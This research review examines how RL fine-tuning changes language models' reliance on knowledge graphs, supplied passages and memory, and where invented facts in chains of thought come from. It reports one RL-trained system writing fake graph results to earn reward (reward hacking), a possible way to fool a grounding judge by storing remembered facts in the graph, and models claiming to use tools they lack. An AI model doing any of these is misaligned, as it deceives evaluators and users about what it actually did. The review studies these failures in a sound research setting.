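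The results show that an answer can be grounded in a graph without being grounded in any source. After RL, 42% of the answers from chains with an unsupported triple still counted as fully grounded. A model could in principle write a remembered fact into the graph and later retrieve it from there, and the judge would still rate the answer as grounded. KBEVO limits this by hiding the question from the model while it writes the triples. The grounding figures come from an earlier version of the system than the main accuracy results, and they depend on the judge.

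Two further tests suggest that the trained model depends on its graph. When Noonan and colleagues replaced the smaller model's graph, average accuracy on three multi-hop sets was 24.6% and 26.2% with graphs from two automatic tools and 37.2% with one written by Gemini, a much larger model, compared with 35.6% with the original graph. They also changed the facts in up to 356 of 1,000 examples to false ones and found that KBEVO still scored well above a text-search model trained with RL. This second comparison somewhat favors KBEVO, because it received the relevant triples ready-made, while the text-search model had to find them in passages cut off at 1,024 characters. Neither test compares the model before and after RL.

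### Why the results differ

The systems differ in several ways, so no single comparison can identify the cause. The table also includes two systems trained on public graphs, KG-Hopper and *KBQA-R1*.

| System | After a failed query | Reward for using the graph | Training before RL | Who wrote the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Kazakov's Qwen models | An empty list | Varies by design | 5,000 examples written by rules | The public |
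| KG-R1 | A specific error message | Valid queries and retrieving a correct answer | None | The public |
| KBQA-R1 | A message listing nearby relations | None | Selected attempts by a larger model | The public |
| KG-Hopper | – | A capped bonus for each query | 500 examples | The public |
| KBEVO | The word "unknown" | None | 6,000 examples from Gemini | The model |

Sun and Kazakov attribute much of the trouble to the interface, which used entity codes and gave uninformative responses when a command failed. KG-R1's results support this explanation. It used the same commands with readable entity names and specific error messages, and scored 65.3% on the same dataset, compared with 40.0% for their best Qwen model of similar size. Part of that gap comes from scoring, since the Qwen model scored 49.5% when its answer only had to contain the right one. Model size doesn't explain the rest, because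 KG-R1 was the smaller model and a seven-billion-parameter version did no better.

Error messages probably account for only some of the difference. When Sun and Kazakov added them to the variety design, peak accuracy in two runs was 37.0% and 36.5%, compared with 34.0% without them. They didn't test readable names. A model can sometimes find a correct answer even when relations are named with codes. In one example from T-REx, KG-R1 received a list of relations with names like P31 and P282, tried them to see what they returned, and included a correct answer in its final list.

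Sun and Kazakov's quotation reward could give a bonus for any entity the model copied into its answer. KG-R1's retrieval reward requires the graph to have returned a correct answer, so looking up Marie Curie's husband would earn nothing from it if he wasn't one. This check needs a reference answer during training, while Sun and Kazakov designed their bonus to work without one.

Rewarding the model for making queries has even less effect. Wang and Yu gave KG-Hopper a reward of 0.5 for its first query, 0.3 more for a second, and nothing for further queries. Leaving out this bonus changed accuracy by 0.32 points on ComplexWebQuestions and by less than one point on each of seven other datasets. RL beat supervised training by 9.2 points on ComplexWebQuestions, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the query bonus.

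KG-Hopper's results don't show whether RL reduced the context gain, because Wang and Yu don't report the trained model's score without the graph. Before any training, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% on that dataset without the graph and 44.8% with it, a context gain of 13.6 points. After RL it scored 61.1% with the graph, so the gain shrank only if accuracy without the graph rose above 47.5%, an increase of more than 16 points. Closed-book RL has produced a rise of about that size on single-hop questions, so a smaller gain is possible. It seems unlikely here, though, because the training used only 2,000 examples and always included the graph.

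**Starting model.** KBQA-R1 and KBEVO got better at using the graph without being rewarded for it, whereas Sun and Kazakov's answer-only design failed completely. KBQA-R1 and KBEVO could already answer questions from their graphs when RL began. *KBQA-R1* reports an F1 of 72.1 on WebQSP after supervised training alone and 83.4 after RL. Sun and Kazakov's starting model almost never succeeded, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce.

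KBEVO needed its supervised stage too. When Noonan and colleagues left it out, the model seldom produced valid lookups, and during RL it stopped making them and answered from memory. Starting RL from even an early checkpoint of the supervised stage prevented this. But a supervised stage isn't always essential. KG-R1 worked without one, perhaps because it was rewarded for each valid query. KBQA-R1 still reached an F1 of 75.2 without one, helped by software that matched the model's wording to relations in the graph.

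**Usefulness of memory.** The stepwise model's reliance on memory fits the two-strategy formula, since it could answer almost a third of the questions from memory but had difficulty searching the graph. Memory was much less useful to KBEVO's models, whose untrained versions averaged only about 12% without any documents.

KBQA-R1 leaves even less room for answering from memory, because its answers must be entity codes or literal values such as dates. A model that could name the Vistula from memory would still have to find the river's code in the graph. Entity codes, which made searching harder for Sun and Kazakov's model, therefore also make it hard for KBQA-R1 to answer without searching.

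## Do RL-trained models follow supplied text when it contradicts what they remember?

RL can make a model better at using correct passages but less likely to follow false ones. In the most informative experiment available, the model's resistance to false passages depended heavily on how many of its training passages were false. That experiment, like most research on conflicts between context and memory, used text. A model might treat a paragraph that puts Warsaw on the Danube differently from the triple (Warsaw, lies on, Danube), so these results apply to knowledge graphs only by analogy.

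### How current models respond to a contradiction

Conflict tests on text work like the test with altered graphs, except that the contradiction comes from a passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran such tests on five finished models, using 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The supplied text was a single confident sentence naming someone else. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer, with the last column covering only 100 of the questions.

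| Model | Sentence placed before the question | Model had already given its own answer | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Changing only the instructions made Claude go from nearly always following the sentence to nearly always ignoring it. This is another reason to use the same prompt before and after RL.

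The high rates in the first column don't always mean that context overrode a correct memory, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own. But in a version of the test that included each model's earlier answer in the same message as the sentence, GPT-5.5 and Claude still followed the sentence on 98% and 93%, respectively, of the questions they had answered correctly.

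Models were less likely to follow contradictory text about well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Claude changed it on 95% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed. If RL strengthens a model's recall, it might also make the model more resistant to contradictory text, but this test can't show that.

Whether models follow a false passage also depends on how it is written. Jeripity Venkata points to two older studies that seem to disagree. In one, researchers swapped names in real passages, and models answered from memory about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent text written for the experiment, and models followed them about 96% of the time. After a name swap, other details in the passage still fit the original name, which may help a model detect the error.

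### The share of false passages in training

The researchers behind *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO. Every attempt had passages in the prompt, and the reward depended on whether the answer matched the true one. They repeated the training with three different shares of false passages. These are the results on multi-hop questions:

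| Training | Accuracy with correct passages | Accuracy with false passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.68% | 13.47% |
| GRPO, 1% of passages false | 73.60% | 14.31% |
| GRPO, 25% false | 74.92% | 20.03% |
| GRPO, 50% false | 77.56% | 26.94% |

The score always compares the answer with the truth, so a higher score in the last column means the model resisted the false passages more often.

When 1% of training passages were false, GRPO improved the model's use of correct passages by 8 points and barely changed how it handled false ones. The two-strategy formula predicts this, since reading the passage nearly always earns the reward when nearly every passage is correct. When half the passages were false, training doubled accuracy on false passages. The share of false passages in training therefore determines much of the model's reliance on context, so two teams using the same algorithm and reward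 could report quite different effects of RL.

The model must have learned to tell some false passages from correct ones, rather than simply to distrust them all, because its accuracy with correct passages also rose as the share of false ones grew. It could have done this by checking each passage against its memory or by picking up on clues in how the false passages were written. A model that relied on such clues would do worse on false passages that lacked them.

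The researchers also tested the model without passages, before and after GRPO with the even mix. They label these results as from a different question set, but the figures match those for the multi-hop set.

| | Without passages | With passages | Effect of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages, before RL | 27.72% | 65.68% | +37.96 points |
| Correct passages, after RL | 32.48% | 77.56% | +45.08 points |
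| False passages, before RL | 25.92% | 13.47% | −12.45 points |
| False passages, after RL | 31.48% | 26.94% | −4.54 points |

The context gain from correct passages rose by about 7 points, even though the model's recall also improved. The damage from false passages shrank by about 8 points. The model therefore came to rely more on context as measured by the context gain, but it probably follows contradicting passages less often. The latter is less certain because the study reports accuracy rather than the context-following rate, and a wrong answer might match neither the passage nor the truth.

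GRPO with the even mix improved accuracy in all four models tested (3 to 14 billion parameters) and on all three kinds of question, with both correct and false passages. But the trained models were still easy to mislead. On the multi-hop questions that Qwen2.5-7B could originally answer without help, its accuracy with false passages was 32% before RL and 58% after.

Much of the added resistance seems to come from training on false passages rather than from RL's rewards. Supervised fine-tuning on the same even mix raised accuracy with false passages to 24.92%, close to GRPO's 26.94%. It helped less than GRPO with correct passages, where accuracy was 71.95%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the supervised model was trained with instructions to favor its own knowledge when it conflicted with the passage.

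### Training a model to fall back on its memory

The same researchers designed a method, Knowledgeable-R1, to strengthen memory. With ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt follows the same false passage, because all the attempts score zero.

Knowledgeable-R1 adds attempts that the model writes from memory, without seeing the passage. The trainer computes how probable each of these attempts would be if the passage were in the prompt, and treats it as another attempt at the question with the passage. Suppose a false passage puts Warsaw on the Danube. If four attempts written from the passage answer "Danube" and four written from memory answer "Vistula", the memory attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update makes the model more likely to answer "Vistula" even when it sees the false passage.

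The method also reduces the penalty when memory fails. If A is the advantage of a memory attempt, the trainer uses:

- A, if A is positive
- β × A, if A is zero or negative, where β lies between 0.01 and 1

The trainer adjusts β during training, and in one experiment β fell to 0.01 within eight steps. Suppose the passage is now correct, all four attempts that use it succeed, and all four memory attempts fail. The memory attempts would have an advantage of −1, but β would reduce it to −0.01. Successful memory attempts keep their full advantage, so training rewards correct answers from memory far more than it penalizes wrong ones.

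To keep the model from overcorrecting, the trainer gives attempts that use the passage a second advantage, calculated by comparing them with one another. The researchers wanted the model to accept a passage that reports a real change, such as a country's new capital. Their tests use correct, false, conflicting and irrelevant passages, but don't separately measure how the model handles facts that have changed.

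On multi-hop questions with false passages, Knowledgeable-R1 reached 43.94% accuracy, compared with 26.94% for GRPO. With correct passages, it reached 75.08%, compared with 77.56% for GRPO. The paper reports that the method causes no degradation when the context is accurate. This is true relative to the untrained model, but not always relative to GRPO. For a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy with correct passages on one set of questions was 59.80%, almost 11 points below GRPO.

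Accuracy can drop on the questions where the passage matters most. On a set built to contain several contradictions, the seven-billion-parameter model with correct passages scored 75.51%, compared with 77.36% for GRPO. It scored slightly higher than GRPO on questions the original model could answer alone (95.21% against 93.15%) but lower on those the original model couldn't (69.06% against 72.20%).

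Developers can adjust this balance by changing the weight on attempts that use the passage. Doubling it raised accuracy on the same set to 78.04% with correct passages, slightly above GRPO, but lowered accuracy with false passages from 37.34% to 32.73%, still well above GRPO's 19.74%.

The researchers argue that their method teaches the model to judge passages rather than to learn how often they are false, because it beat GRPO even when only 1% of the training passages were false. But the margin was small, 17.34% against 14.31%. The method's own score rose to 43.94% when half the training passages were false, so it evidently also depends heavily on the training mix.

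### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

An early comparison of a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model found almost no difference in how they treated context. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with either a correct passage or a false or irrelevant one written by GPT-4o mini.

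| Passage | What the test counted | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Responses containing the correct answer | 69% | 70% |
| False | Responses containing the passage's false answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Responses declining to answer | 93% | 94% |

Both models gave the false answer more often than the correct one. The correct passages came from the original dataset and may have been harder to read than the generated ones, which could explain the difference.

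R1's chain of thought shows that it sometimes followed a passage after noticing that the passage was wrong. One passage claimed that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1 recalled that Oslo lies near 60 degrees north and the Arctic Circle near 66, suspected a mistake, and named a mountain range near the true crossing. It then answered "Oslo" because it took the question to be about the passage. An evaluator who saw only the answer might conclude that R1 didn't know the geography.

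In a separate test, R1 was given reviews labelled positive or negative and asked to label a new one. Its accuracy was 98% when all the example labels were correct and 6% when all were reversed, so it mostly followed the examples even when they contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words.

These results show that a model can go through a great deal of RL and still follow its context, but they are weak evidence about what RL changed. R1 and V3 share a base model, but R1's final training started with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them for reasoning, followed by RL. The effects of the two stages could have cancelled out. A test of 100 questions could also easily miss a difference of several points. Both models are now old, and we can't infer much from either result about how current training affects reliance on context.

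### Supervised training can raise context use and then lower it

Context use can drop during training without RL. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found a drop during instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and good responses. They tested models repeatedly during this training, using passages that contradicted well-known facts. The share of tests in which Llama2-7B followed the passage rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving.

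The pattern appeared in three model families and with three sets of training examples. It also appeared outside question answering, in a test that asked for a phrase beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" and ending in "heavy", although the familiar ending is "fonder". The models got better at following this instruction early in training and then got worse.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the drop. It remained when they removed training examples that overlapped with the test facts, so the model hadn't just memorised contrary answers. It also remained when they trained only on examples that came with context.

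They attribute the fall to training examples in which the context repeats a fact the model has already memorized. The model can answer a question about which instrument Einstein played from either the passage or memory, but it needs the passage to answer one about an unknown person called Emmy. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them makes it rely more on the context. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where it can also improve by using memory. Their mathematical analysis of a very simple model produces the same rise and fall.

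This cause may be weaker in RL with an outcome reward. Supervised training can keep making the example text more probable even after the model answers correctly. Under GRPO, a familiar question has no effect on the model once every attempt is right. But familiar questions that some attempts still get wrong could push the model in either direction, so a similar decline is still possible.

Timing also matters in studies of RL. If Goyal and colleagues had tested Llama2-7B only at the start and the end, they would have seen a rise of about five points and missed the peak. RL usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, and where that model is on this curve could affect whether its context use later rises or falls.

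Other studies of supervised training also indicate that the training examples affect how much a model relies on supplied text. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to extract information from text the user provides. Examples that depended on such text were rare in all three training sets they examined, and they suggest that this scarcity teaches the model to give the user's words less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with context drew more on the supplied information and less on their memory.

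### Two answers that may come from memorised data

Individual answers sometimes suggest that an RL-trained model ignored its context, but they are hard to interpret. In *ConvMem*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) discuss MemAgent, a model trained with RL to read very long documents in segments while updating a short set of notes. One question asked whether Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green was known for animation. The document and the question both used the name "Lev Yilmaz", but MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which was also the dataset's reference answer.

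Zhang and colleagues consider "Levni" a typo in the dataset. If they are right, a model that reproduces it has probably memorised the dataset's answer, since it could hardly have got the same error from the document. "Levni" might also be the filmmaker's full first name, which the model could have learned elsewhere. Either way, the name seems to have come from memory. But the model could have learned it before RL, because the questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that has been public since 2018.

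Another question was which writers worked with Ellie Goulding on her album *Delirium*. The documents described two songs from the album with overlapping lists of writers, but the reference answer included only the writers of one. Trained models gave that shorter list, while untrained ones tended to combine the two lists. The trained models may have memorised the answer, or they may have learned that short answers score better.

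RL raised the share of MemAgent's answers that matched or overlapped with the reference by an average of 15 points on the dataset used for training and 6 points on a new one. The smaller gain is consistent with some memorisation of the training data, but the RL-trained model still beat the untrained version at five of the six document lengths in the new dataset. These scores suggest a milder problem than Zhang and colleagues describe when they say that performance "collapses" on the new dataset. The two cases are therefore anecdotes about possible failures, and we can't use them to estimate how often RL causes such failures.

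### When following the context is the wrong behaviour

Following the context is a mistake when someone asks the model to check a claim, or when a search returns false or malicious text. Canedo cites research that calls the right balance "situated faithfulness", meaning that a model relies on its context only when warranted.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. When asked to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was still influenced by the accompanying passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 also sometimes failed to follow the passage when told to use nothing else, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the two matched.

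A model can't learn this distinction from an outcome reward unless the training questions include both situations and score each one correctly. In the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, a passage that contradicted a correct memory was always false, so resisting it earned the reward. In a company's knowledge graph, a triple that contradicts the model's memory is often a genuine update, such as a facility's new operator. Training a model for unreliable search results could therefore make it worse at reading a graph that is newer than its memory.

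## Where do invented facts in a chain of thought come from?

Invented facts have several sources, and most of them exist without RL fine-tuning, though RL can make some of them more common. The strongest evidence comes from tool use. After RL with reasoning, the rate at which a small model acted as if a missing tool were available rose from 35% to 90%. The evidence on false statements about supplied triples is weaker, because most of it comes from studies that didn't compare a model before and after RL.

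The table illustrates five sources of invented facts, using the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace. Ordinary chat models have usually had some RL already, so "without RL" here means without RL for reasoning or tool use.

| Source | Example | Role of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris, a city often mentioned with her name | Exists without RL; effect of RL unclear |
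| Reward for a whole chain | The Kraków chain earns a reward because it ends at the Vistula | Arises only in RL; may amplify false steps |
| Fabricated results | The model writes its own search result, which gives Kraków as her birthplace | Exists without RL; one RL-trained system did it to earn reward |
| Missing tools | The model has no graph but claims to have looked up her birthplace | Exists without RL; RL amplified it in a controlled experiment |
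| Misreading | The model takes Paris from the triple about Pierre Curie | Exists without RL; effect of RL unclear |

The same false sentence can have different causes. A model that writes "Marie Curie was born in Paris" may have associated her with the city or misread the triple giving her husband's birthplace. To find out which, an experimenter has to change something, such as the triples, and see whether the false statement changes too.

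### Related facts from memory

Stating related facts can help a model remember an answer, even when the question needs only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with closed-book questions, such as who wrote a given book. They ran their main experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without reasoning.

To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of its length, they replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows accuracy with one attempt per question. The last row leaves out up to 4% of the questions.

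| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Dummy text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A model does some computation for each word-fragment, so even meaningless dummy text gives it more computation before it answers. A single "Let me think" helped less than the long version, so the gain didn't come only from switching on the reasoning mode. Dummy text provided most of the benefit of real reasoning with one attempt, but never fully matched it over as many as 100 attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, dummy text became less helpful beyond about 2,000 word-fragments.

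Gekhman and colleagues then tested the content of the reasoning. They had another model extract the facts from each chain of thought, and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off and the remaining facts in the prompt, the model did considerably better than with dummy text of similar length. It did better still when the list of facts replaced the reasoning, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it could when given the facts it had recalled about earlier kings.

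Because these experiments changed the text before the answer, they show that both extra computation and related facts cause better recall. They also suggest that a chain of thought contains unrequested facts because those facts help the model recall the answer. The model has to recall those facts too, and some of them are wrong.

The researchers had a model with web search check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question to see how much the false ones matter. On SimpleQA-Verified, chains whose facts were all correct reached the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

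Hard questions could explain much of this gap, since they tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains with and without a false fact on the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of chains with a false fact against that of chains without one, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes through the origin, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time without a false fact would do so 42% or 43% of the time with one.

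This is still a correlation. A model that settles on the wrong person early may then state false facts about that person and give a wrong answer, without the false facts causing the error. Success rates measured on as few as ten chains are also noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The checker marked a fact as false when it found no evidence for it, so some obscure but true facts probably counted as false. An experimenter could test causation by inserting a false fact into a chain and letting the model continue.

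False facts had only a small effect on accuracy. Among chains with at least one fact, the expected accuracy was 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Leaving out the chains with a false fact raised these figures to 31.3% and 59.8%.

The study doesn't show whether RL makes false facts more common, because it compared reasoning with no reasoning in finished models. It also tested them closed-book, and a model given triples has less need to recall related facts. However, a model that learned to recall such facts during closed-book RL might keep doing so when it has the triples.

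Association can also cause a model to answer incorrectly when it knows the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because his name is closely linked with the theory. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many of the errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

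Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often the model saw each association in its training data. Their mathematical argument assumes much of that conclusion, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. Their experiments do show that a model can choose wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge and the prompt states the deciding fact. Similar failures occurred before RL was used for reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite earlier translation and summarisation systems that added content that wasn't in their source texts.

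### Rewards for a whole chain

An outcome reward gives a false step the same credit as a true one if the final answer is right. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this kind of RL makes models state more false facts in their reasoning, but their main evidence is about final answers. They compared six pairs of models, each an ordinary model and a reasoning model, on three tests of factual accuracy. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for two of those pairs and for two OpenAI models they tested separately.

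| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, but o1 did better than GPT-4o, so RL for reasoning doesn't always make answers less truthful. The largest drops were in distilled models, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs rather than by RL. HaluEval-QA asks which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 11.6% suggests many outputs failed for another reason, such as breaking off early or using a format the scorer couldn't read.

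Li and Ng examined the reasoning in 200 cases that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect intermediate steps. Less often, R1 reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer, or found the right answer and then reasoned to a wrong one. This sample contains only R1's failures, so it can't show that R1 writes more false steps than V3 overall.

They also give three mathematical arguments. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right. In the simplest form of this training, a wrong attempt has no effect on the weights and a right one pushes them by an amount g. The average push is then pg, and its variance is p(1 − p)g². Li and Ng describe this variance as extremely high when p is small, but it actually approaches zero. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average push:

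p(1 − p)g² / (pg)² = (1 − p) / p

This ratio is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 99 when 1% do, so learning from very hard questions is noisy. But noise can push a model away from false statements as easily as towards them, so it doesn't explain an increase in false statements.

They also argue that a model must keep trying varied outputs to find rewarded ones, which makes false statements more likely. The proof assumes that every untried output has a minimum probability, instead of deriving that minimum from the reward. In practice, RL can reduce variety, as it did in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text games, where the models became more decisive.

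Li and Ng also show that a model gets no training signal to change if it always gives the same wrong answer, because every attempt scores zero. This explains how a false belief could survive RL, but not how RL would create one. All three arguments treat the output as a single unit, so none of them covers a false step in a chain that reaches the right answer.

The more convincing explanation is that GRPO credits every step in a chain according to the final answer. It therefore reinforces the false birthplace in the Kraków chain, and it discourages a correct reading of "Warsaw" if the chain then gives the wrong river. Whether false steps become more common overall depends on how often the chains that contain them reach the right answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' closed-book data, chains with false facts did so less often, so an outcome reward should discourage false facts on average. This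 effect would be weak on questions where chains with and without false facts are right almost equally often.

In Noonan and colleagues' system, RL made unsupported triples more common in the graphs that the model wrote. This is more direct evidence that RL can increase unsupported statements, but writing a graph is a different task from writing a chain of thought.

### How FSPO scores each sentence

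Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), adds a score for each sentence of the reasoning. An automated checker compares the sentence with a set of evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. It gives +1 if the evidence supports the sentence, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if neither is true. The total reward is:

R = answer reward + average sentence score

The table applies this to the four chains for the river question, using the triples as evidence. The advantages have not yet been divided by the standard deviation.

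| Chain | Sentence scores | Total reward | Advantage with answer reward only | Advantage with sentence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | +1 | 2 | +0.25 | +1.25 |
| Memory | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Kraków | −1, 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Poznań | −1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

With sentence scores, training discourages the Kraków chain and encourages Reading five times as much as Memory.

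FSPO also adjusts the advantage within a chain. It flips the sign of the advantage for words in contradicted sentences when the chain's advantage is positive, and for words in supported sentences when it is negative. A model can therefore learn from a correct step even when it gets the answer wrong.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 multi-hop questions, with a score for each sentence, and about 8,000 maths problems, with ordinary rewards. The model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the maths problems in MATH-500. Much of this improvement could have come from RL in general, but FSPO also did better on both tests than ordinary GRPO on the same questions, and its reasoning was more factual at a similar length.

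The experiment changed the reward, so it is good evidence that scoring each sentence makes reasoning more factual than scoring only the answer does. It doesn't show that scoring only the answer made the reasoning less factual than it was before training.

### Fabricated search results

A model can also invent the results of its own search. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from a version of KG-R1 trained with PPO, a method in which a second model estimates the expected reward. The question was who directed the film *Inception*, and a normal query to the graph returns Christopher Nolan. The PPO-trained model wrote a valid query but then wrote the result itself, in the format the graph's software uses, listing Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its final answer named Nolan as director and the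 other four as co-directors.

The researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They report that the second model couldn't tell the fake results from real ones. If the scoring program accepted fake results as retrieved, a model could more easily earn KG-R1's bonus for retrieving a correct answer by writing a long list of names. Many trainers leave the tool's text out of the weight updates, but that may not prevent this, because the model itself wrote the fake result. If the fake result stays in the updates, a reward would make similar fabrications more likely.

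It is unclear whether PPO was responsible, because the PPO run also left out the rewards for valid queries and correct formatting at each turn. With GRPO but without those rewards, accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 65.3% to 52.0%, compared with 35.7% for the PPO run. The missing rewards could therefore explain a little under half of the PPO run's drop in accuracy. The study doesn't report how often either version fabricated results, so this example shows that an RL-trained model can fabricate results but not how much RL contributes.

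Models that haven't had RL for tool use also fabricate tool results. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to find a restaurant's address with a named tool that it didn't have. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

### Missing tools

Yin and colleagues tested how RL affects this behaviour. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. In one, the user asks for the tool by name but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They excluded requests that a model could answer from memory, so the right response is to say that the tool isn't available. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if the model used or claimed to have the missing tool, made up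 another tool, or simply answered the question.

They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on artificial tasks that require tools. One had to reason before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
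| After RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The rate with no tools is the better measure of invention, because using a calculator for a weather question is a mistake but not a false statement. RL with reasoning greatly amplified a failure that the model already had. The two training runs used the same tasks, rewards and settings, so requiring a reasoning step caused the difference between them. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, gaining 0.23 compared with 0.06. It may have hallucinated more partly because training had changed its behaviour more, and not because of the reasoning itself.

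The choice of training tasks probably contributed too. Each task came with the tools it required, so the model could never earn a reward by reporting a missing tool. Under the two-strategy formula, a response that never earns a reward becomes rarer.

Yin and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that don't involve tools. Both hallucination rates still rose during training, so the model can't simply have learned to overuse tools. The researchers suggest that RL strengthens a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. Another possible explanation is that every problem has an answer, so the training rewards attempts to answer and never rewards declining. Adding unsolvable problems, with a reward for recognising them, would help test this.

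A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the results. After RL on tool use with reasoning, the model's score on one instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. When the model had no tools, it used tools it hadn't been given 90.2% of the time, and an explicit instruction not to do so lowered that rate only to 87.5%.

Reasoning can increase hallucination even when the weights stay the same. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it was given an irrelevant tool. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses that could easily be chance. Larger models generally did better. With no tools, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 had a rate of 1.0% in its ordinary version and 4.4% in its reasoning version. The 90% rate is therefore a poor guide to how larger models behave, although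 the reasoning version did worse in every pair tested.

Yin and colleagues looked for a cause of hallucination by measuring how much RL changed the model's internal representations. After training on maths, the representations had changed much more for tool requests than for maths problems, and the researchers took this as a sign that RL disrupts the processing of tool requests. But after training on tool use, the representations had changed by similar amounts for both, although this training greatly increased hallucination. The size of the change is therefore at best correlated with hallucination.

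A model should report when the graph lacks a triple it needs, just as it should report a missing tool. Sun and Kazakov's RL-trained models answered from memory when the graph returned nothing. A model that did this when asked about a private fact would have to invent the answer.

### Misread triples

Models also make false statements when the correct triples are in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found a 29.65% hallucination rate with retrieved triples in systems that guide a model with prompts, without RL training on graphs. Misreading triples therefore doesn't require such training, although the figure also includes other kinds of error.

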